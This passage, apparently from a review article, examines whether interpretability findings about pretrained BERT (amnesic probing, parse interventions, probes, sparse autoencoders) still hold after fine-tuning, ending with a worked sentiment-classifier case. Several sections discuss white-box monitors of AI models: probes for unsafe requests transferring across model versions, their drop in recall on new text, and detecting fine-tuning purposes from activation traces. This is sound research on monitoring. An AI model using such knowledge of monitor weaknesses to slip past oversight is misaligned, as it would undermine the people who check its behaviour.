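1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the top-layer vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w, each vector h becomes h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. If w is (1, 0), for example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).
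3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any large part of a vector does some damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and it predicted 94% of them correctly before any removal.

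| Property | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
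| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

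The large drops are harder to interpret. Removing dependency relations left only 30 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In their version of the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for dependency relations and the 45 tags.

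They then tried two more precise methods, which remove at most one direction per label. Mean projection removes the direction of the difference between the average vector for a label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use.

| Property | Original method (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 7.1 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
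| Part of speech, 45 tags | 12.3 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 61.9 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

Removing equally many random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher, so these smaller drops reflect the targeted information. Most of the lost accuracy was on function words. Removing the 12-tag information cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 88% to 21% but did not change accuracy on verbs. BERT evidently uses grammatical information to predict words, but the original experiment greatly overestimated how much. For dependency relations, accuracy fell 87 points with the original method and between 7 and 15 points with the new ones.

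All three methods remove only information that a linear classifier can find, and some of what they remove may merely correlate with the property. More fundamentally, these experiments test the pretrained model on its original task. They show that a property can be decodable even when the model doesn't use it, but they don't show which properties a fine-tuned BERT uses.

### Changing the parse inside a fine-tuned model

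The closest thing to a direct test of whether fine-tuned BERT uses syntax involves ambiguous sentences. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, depending on the parse. If a question-answering model uses syntax, changing the parse encoded in its vectors should change its answer to "Who had the telescope?"

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, trained a probe to predict the parse tree from a layer's vectors. They then kept the probe fixed, adjusted the vectors in small steps until it predicted a different parse, and ran the remaining layers on the result. Pretrained BERT's word predictions shifted as expected, but the answers of a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD did not, so they concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't use syntax in this way.

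A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found that the negative result for SQuAD was probably due to a flaw in the method. If a vector contains two copies of the same syntactic information, the probe may read one while the model uses the other, in which case changing the probe's copy has no effect on the answer. They estimated that at layer 4 of the SQuAD model, one half of each vector contained 2.7 units of information about a word's depth in the parse tree, the other half 2.8, and the whole vector also 2.8, so the two halves largely duplicated each other.

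They hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, which forces the probe to learn every copy. Using these probes to change the parse shifted the SQuAD model's answers on all three sets of ambiguous questions, though much less on two of them. Inserting the correct parse at layer 4 also improved the model's answers to questions that depend on agreement, such as what was green in "the keys by the cabinet which was green". These results are good evidence that a fine-tuned BERT can use syntax.

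For MNLI, the improved method still found no evidence that the model uses the parse. On pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green", the model always predicted "implies", and changing the parse never shifted its probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. The same was true of a model trained on both MNLI and HANS, even though it got 99% right on a sample of HANS pairs.

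This result fits the view that MNLI models neglect syntax, but it isn't conclusive. When a model is very confident, its scores can change substantially while its probabilities barely move. With two labels, for example, if one label's lead in score falls from 8 to 5, its probability only falls from 99.97% to 99.3%. Comparing the scores directly would be a more sensitive test.

The result for the model trained on HANS also does not fit well with the conclusion that extra examples lead BERT to use its syntax. The choice of examples may explain the difference. A model trained on HANS itself can learn the templates, whereas Min and colleagues added altered MNLI sentences and saw improvements on other constructions. Changing the parse inside a model trained their way would help show whether it uses its syntax, but nobody seems to have done this.

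### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li and colleagues studied whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are the ones that produce the answer. They took four text-generating models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B) and fine-tuned all the weights of each model separately on each of six datasets: SST-2 and Yelp for sentiment, SQuAD and CoQA for question answering, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for English-French translation.

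In every model and dataset tested, a layer-by-layer comparison using CKA showed that fine-tuning changed the representations most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, that is about the last three layers. Changes in attention were spread more widely over the layers and differed between models and tasks.

To find the parts of the model that drive its answers, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component, such as an attention head, passes its output to a later one. The method estimates how much the answer would suffer if an edge carried the wrong information:

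1. Run the model on a normal input, such as "a sometimes tedious film".
2. Run it again with the crucial word masked, and record how much the signal along each edge changes.
3. Calculate how sensitive the answer is to each signal. The measure of the answer is the score of the correct label minus that of the best wrong one.
4. Multiply the change in the signal by the sensitivity, average over many inputs and ignore the sign.

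If masking "tedious" changes a signal by 0.5, and each unit of that signal adds 2 to the correct label's lead, the edge gets a score of 1. This linear approximation avoids replacing the signals one edge at a time, but it can be wrong when a large change has a disproportionate effect.

Li and colleagues therefore checked the 400 highest-scoring edges in each model. With only those edges, the models kept at least 90% of their original performance. Replacing the signals on those edges with signals from the masked input cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method finds important edges, but the drop from replacing signals on random edges shows that many others matter too.

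The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. On a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (spread evenly), their distribution scored between 0.40 and 0.74, while the attention changes scored higher. Li and colleagues compared the two patterns across layers and concluded from this that change is only weakly related to causal importance. They don't give a correlation coefficient, so it's unclear how weak the relationship is.

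A component's attribution score may not match how much it changed during fine-tuning, because the score measures everything the component contributes in the fine-tuned model, including what it could already do. An attention head that picked out words like "tedious" before fine-tuning may need almost no change to be essential for sentiment classification. A layer can also change a lot without affecting which label the model chooses. To measure how much the changes themselves contribute, researchers have to undo them, as Hao and colleagues did when they restored BERT-large's pretrained layers.

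Li and colleagues also tested whether important components cause interference between tasks. When two tasks relied on many of the same components, fine-tuning on one tended to harm the other more. Freezing the shared components while fine-tuning on the first task improved performance on the second in all nine cases they tested, by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these models is BERT, and the study doesn't test syntax. Masking a sentiment word or an answer identifies the components that carry its content, not those that represent who did what to whom. The same method could test syntax by comparing "The judge called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge", which differ only in structure.

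### "Task-specific" upper layers and "linguistic" lower layers

Research on BERT is often summarized as showing that the lower layers are linguistic and that fine-tuning makes the upper layers task-specific. This is roughly right about where representations change and where linguistic information is easiest to decode, but it goes well beyond the evidence if taken as an explanation of how the model reaches its answers.

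A lower layer may be essential to the task even if fine-tuning hardly changes it. In the experiments on ambiguous sentences, changing the parse typically had more effect in earlier layers than in later ones. The SQuAD model therefore uses some of the syntax in the lower half of the network to answer questions.

Linguistic information can also matter in the upper layers. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-tag part-of-speech information from one layer of pretrained BERT at a time, with the words visible. Removing it from layer 11 damaged word prediction the most, by about 41 points. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it. These figures come from the method that removes too much, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Still, they contradict the idea that BERT no longer uses part-of-speech information in its upper layers.

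Calling the lower layers linguistic is most misleading for MNLI. Probes find plenty of syntax there, but HANS and the parse-changing experiment suggest that it has little influence on the model's answers. The model may mainly use word identities from those layers to detect which words the two sentences share.

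## What an analysis of the pretrained model shows about a deployed one

Suppose a researcher finds that layer 7 of pretrained BERT encodes the parse tree of a sentence. A company has fine-tuned the same BERT to classify customer reviews and wants to use the finding to explain the classifier's mistakes. That inference needs four premises:

1. The same layer of the fine-tuned model still contains the information.
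2. The layer encodes it in the same way, so tools built for the pretrained model can still read it.
3. The information plays the same part in producing the output.
4. All of this holds for the texts that the deployed model receives.

Some uses of an analysis of the pretrained model require fewer assumptions than others. For example, explaining a classifier's mistake requires assuming that the information affects the output, but monitoring the classifier with a probe trained on the pretrained model does not.

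### Whether the layer still contains the information

The evidence is mostly good that findings about the lower and middle layers of pretrained BERT still hold after fine-tuning. Known exceptions include findings about the parse tree at layer 7 after fine-tuning on tagging or semantic role labelling, and about word order after long fine-tuning on QQP or MNLI.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020), Zhao, Dufter and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict which of 34 semantic classes a word belongs to in context, using only the word's vector. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who studied newer models.) For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy". They then fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks and trained new probes on each resulting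 model. The new probes did slightly better than the original ones after fine-tuning on MRPC and slightly worse after SST-2 and named-entity recognition. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered the F1 score at the top layer from 0.835 to 0.735.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves this information well, but that seems too generous for tagging. Before fine-tuning, the top layer scored only about 0.16 higher than a plain average of the sentence's word embeddings, so a loss of 0.10 removes well over half of that lead.

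### Old probes on a fine-tuned BERT

A retrained probe can adapt to a new encoding, so it can't show whether the old encoding survives. Zhao and colleagues therefore also applied the probes they had trained on pretrained BERT, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning on tagging, the old probes had an F1 score of 0.072 at the top layer, compared with 0.735 for the retrained ones. Most of the information was still there, but the old probes could recover almost none of it.

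In the lower layers, the old probes worked about as well as before. In the upper layers, their scores fell more after fine-tuning on tagging and named-entity recognition than on SST-2 and MRPC. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the first two tasks train every word's vector directly, while SST-2 and MRPC train only the [CLS] vector. Their probes read word vectors, so an old probe may do worse on [CLS] after sentence classification than these results indicate. The researchers also tested on Wikipedia sentences rather than film reviews, where a sentiment model's representations have probably changed more.

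A probe trained before fine-tuning can fail afterward for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason. For example, a linear probe might output "yes" for a word with vector h when w·h + b > 0, where w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Before fine-tuning, the "yes" words have vectors at (1, 0) and the "no" words at (−1, 0).

- **Shift:** Fine-tuning adds (−3, 0) to every vector. The scores are now −2 and −4, so the probe answers "no" every time. It still ranks the words correctly, and a new threshold of −3 would repair it.
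- **Rotation:** Fine-tuning turns every vector by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both scores are now 0, and no threshold can separate the words. The probe needs a new direction.

F1 depends on the threshold, so the fall to 0.072 could come from either kind of change. Refitting only the threshold would have helped tell them apart.

### Old probes on newer models

Probes trained on a pretrained model have worked much better on fine-tuned versions of some newer models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four pretrained models to recognise requests that a model should refuse. The 450 training prompts included pairs with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He then applied the probes unchanged to an instruction-tuned chat version of each model and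 to a distilled version, which was fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model.

He measured AUC, which is the share of all possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt in which the probe gives the unsafe prompt the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. On the pretrained models, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on types of prompt left out of training. The table shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated, and how AUC changed on these prompts and on a separate test set.

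| Later version | Rotation | Change in AUC, same dataset | Change in AUC, separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Instruction-tuned | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

Rotations of this size do limited damage to an old probe. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and only the direction between them rotates, by an angle θ, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it keeps 87%, and for clouds two standard deviations apart, AUC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.89. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from their angles. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

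These results are compatible with the collapse in BERT. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a shift that sharply lowers an F1 score can leave AUC unchanged. Tsatsos also mostly used layers below the top, about two-thirds of the way up in the smallest model. His fine-tuned models still predict the next word, whereas a tagger has a new output layer in place of the one that predicts words.

The best argument for using a pretrained model's tools on a fine-tuned one is that the fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained model's encoding. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which were trained separately but have the same number of layers and the same vector length. The probes did no better than chance. Matching dimensions are therefore not enough for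 a probe to transfer, and Tsatsos's probes probably succeeded in large part because Tsatsos's models shared an origin.

Bakker and Louizos also developed probes that can transfer between unrelated models. These probes represent each vector by its angles to the vectors of a fixed set of example texts, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. They held up better than ordinary probes after Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on refusals, but they could still miss information that was present. Probes for whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUC of 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS 20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

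### Feature dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison of two models than a single probe does. They learn a large dictionary of directions (features) and rebuild each vector from a few of them. If a dictionary trained on a pretrained model also reconstructs the fine-tuned model's vectors, the two models encode much of their information along similar directions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, replaced the vectors in a middle layer of two chat models with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. The chat models predicted words almost as well with autoencoders trained on the pretrained models as with autoencoders trained on the chat models themselves. The transfer failed on a third model, Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning.

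The old dictionary also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with exceptionally long vectors, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The researchers left these tokens out of their main results. Excluding them could matter more in BERT, because its start marker is [CLS], the only token a sentence classifier uses. For Mistral 7B, the researchers fixed the problem by training the old dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train a new one.

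In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six models at about 35%, 55% and 75% of their depth. The variation that the old dictionary failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when they switched from pretraining text to chat conversations, and by only another 2% to 3% when they switched from the pretrained model to the chat model.

Neither study tested the top layers, where BERT's old probes failed. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in Dream 7B, which is pretrained to fill in masked tokens, as BERT is, but generates text. On the instruction-tuned version, the old dictionary worked almost as well as a new one at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, it did much worse, especially on the model's own responses. This matches the pattern in BERT, although instruction tuning is very different from training on sentiment classification.

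When a tool trained on the pretrained model, such as a probe, fails on the fine-tuned one, it may be possible to translate the fine-tuned model's vectors instead of retraining the tool. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to transfer dictionaries between models of different sizes. For BERT-base, one could run both models on the same unlabelled text and fit a map from the fine-tuned vectors at one layer to the pretrained vectors at that layer. The map would have 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 weights. If the original probe works on the translated vectors, the layer has kept the information but encodes it differently.

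### Whether the information plays the same part

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's vectors well even if its features have taken on different roles. Galichin and colleagues compared the features active in each version of the model for the 13% to 17% of tokens whose vectors had changed most. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. The dictionary used 100 features per vector, so the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

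They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features become active. The ratios probably exaggerate this effect, because they come from the most altered tokens, and a small change can swap features close to the cut-off of 100. But the researchers also tested one case causally, and found that features with little connection to harmful requests in a pretrained model helped produce refusals in its chat version. A researcher who labelled those features using the pretrained model would have missed their new role.

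Other evidence suggests that an analysis of the pretrained model can still apply to the fine-tuned one. In earlier work that Tsatsos reviews, the components that track which entity has which attribute still did so after fine-tuning, and more strongly. BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD can also still use syntax to answer questions.

Even so, this is the weakest premise for a BERT classifier, because fine-tuning replaces the output layer. The pretrained model predicts a masked word from that word's top-layer vector, while a sentence classifier uses only the [CLS] vector. Amnesic probing of word prediction therefore can't show what a sentiment classifier uses. A high similarity score can't show this either, since Li and colleagues found that how much a layer changes is a poor indicator of its causal importance.

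### Whether the findings hold on deployment text

Tools can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in his original dataset, but on the same pretrained models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the separate test set. Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. For the same model, AUC fell from 0.78 on MATH to 0.63 on GSM8K. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that in Gemma 2, dictionary features for whether a question is answerable also transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

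Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes BERT's representations more for text from the fine-tuning domain than for other text. Probing a deployed classifier on Wikipedia or newspaper text can therefore overstate how well findings about the pretrained model hold for the text the classifier was fine-tuned to handle.

### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

It would be convenient if findings about the pretrained model at least held on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that they may not hold completely. They studied 33 text-generating models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. Their method was simple:

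1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the old vector from the new one for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average these differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
4. Translate the average differences into words, or add one to the model's vectors while it writes and see what it produces.

Between 20% and 80% of the 20 most prominent words were related to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on false baking facts produced words like "culinary", and adding the difference made it write about cakes in response to an unrelated request. An AI agent given these results and five exchanges with each model identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the results, even with 50 exchanges.

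The traces also affect predictions. In three models, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each vector along the average difference with its value before fine-tuning. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. They interpret the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking whatever the input.

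This is compatible with the finding that BERT changes little on unrelated text, partly because RSA can miss a change that all tokens share. Suppose all the vectors have the same length, and fine-tuning adds the same vector to each, also of that length and at right angles to them all. Each cosine similarity s then becomes (s + 1)/2, which leaves the RSA score at exactly 1. Real shifts won't fit these conditions exactly, but the RSA score can still be high when the shared change is large.

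Averaging can also reveal a change too small to notice in any one text. If the difference along some direction varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, a constant shift of 0.1 is hard to detect in a single text. Over 10,000 independent texts, the standard error of the average is only 0.01, so the shift is clear. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve most of the relationships between words while slightly changing every vector in a way that reflects the fine-tuning data.

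The result may not extend to BERT classifiers, which the study did not include. Always representing baking helps a model generate text about baking because it makes baking words more probable, but always representing films helps a sentiment classifier much less because it doesn't help distinguish good reviews from bad. The traces also depend on how broad the fine-tuning data is. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace, and adding 4,000 general texts to 40,000 narrow ones weakened the traces considerably, though it sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well.

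### A worked case: a sentiment classifier

A hotel chain might fine-tune BERT-base on the film reviews in SST-2 and use it to sort guests' reviews. Hotel reviews are closer to the training data than Wikipedia is, but still different, so neither of Merchant and colleagues' comparisons quite fits. The table shows how far the chain could rely on research about the pretrained model.

| Finding about pretrained BERT | Apply it to the classifier? | Reason |
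|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 contain parts of speech | Yes | Probes found this information intact after SST-2 |
| Layers 5–8 contain parts of speech and phrases | Yes, after a quick check on hotel reviews | Probes found it intact up to layer 9, but on other text |
| Layers 5–8 contain the parse tree | Only after a check | Structural probes have covered other tasks, with mixed results |
| Layers 10–12 contain parts of speech and phrases | Only after a check | Probe accuracy dropped significantly in these layers |
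| The [CLS] vector contains a given property | Only after a check | Fine-tuning trains this vector directly |
| BERT uses a property to predict words | No | The classifier has a different output |

Three inexpensive checks would cover most of the uncertainty, and none requires further fine-tuning.

One way to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned models is to run about 1,000 hotel reviews and 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both and calculate RSA scores for each layer. [CLS] needs separate scores because it would make up very little of a random sample of tokens. Measuring the average difference between the two models' vectors can also catch shifts that RSA misses. A layer that scores much lower on the reviews than on Wikipedia needs closer examination, whatever earlier studies found there.

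**Old and retrained probes.** Train a part-of-speech probe on newspaper sentences, using one layer of the pretrained model, and test it on hotel reviews with hand-checked labels. Then apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Finally, train a new probe on the fine-tuned model's vectors for the same newspaper sentences. The following results are invented:

| Probe | Model | Test text | Accuracy (%) |
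|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Pretrained | Newspaper | 97 |
| Old | Pretrained | Hotel reviews | 93 |
| Old | Fine-tuned | Hotel reviews | 70 |
| Retrained | Fine-tuned | Hotel reviews | 91 |

In this example, the change of text lowers accuracy by 4 points and fine-tuning lowers it by another 23. Retraining the probe recovers 21 of the 23, so fine-tuning mostly changed how the layer encodes the information and removed little of it. The remaining 2 points may be noise, since with 2,000 labelled words and an accuracy of about 90%, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and more if errors cluster within reviews. If retraining had recovered almost nothing, the layer would probably have lost the information, or at least stored it in a form this kind of probe can't read.

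To find out whether the classifier uses negation, the chain can intervene on its input, starting with pairs such as "The room was clean" and "The room was not clean". If the classifier gives both the same label, knowing that a probe can find negation in layer 6 won't help much to explain its answers.

If the classifier labels negated sentences correctly, the next step is to train a probe at layer 6 to detect whether a word is negated, remove that information with LEACE or mean projection, and run the remaining layers. The score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is a more sensitive measure than the probability. If this difference rises for the negated sentences but stays about the same for the others, and removing random directions has no such effect, the classifier probably uses the negation information at layer 6.

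Finding no effect would be less conclusive, because the vectors may contain a second copy of the information, or later layers may recompute it from the word "not". Repeating the test at several layers would be more informative, and the pretrained findings are a reasonable guide to which layers to try first.
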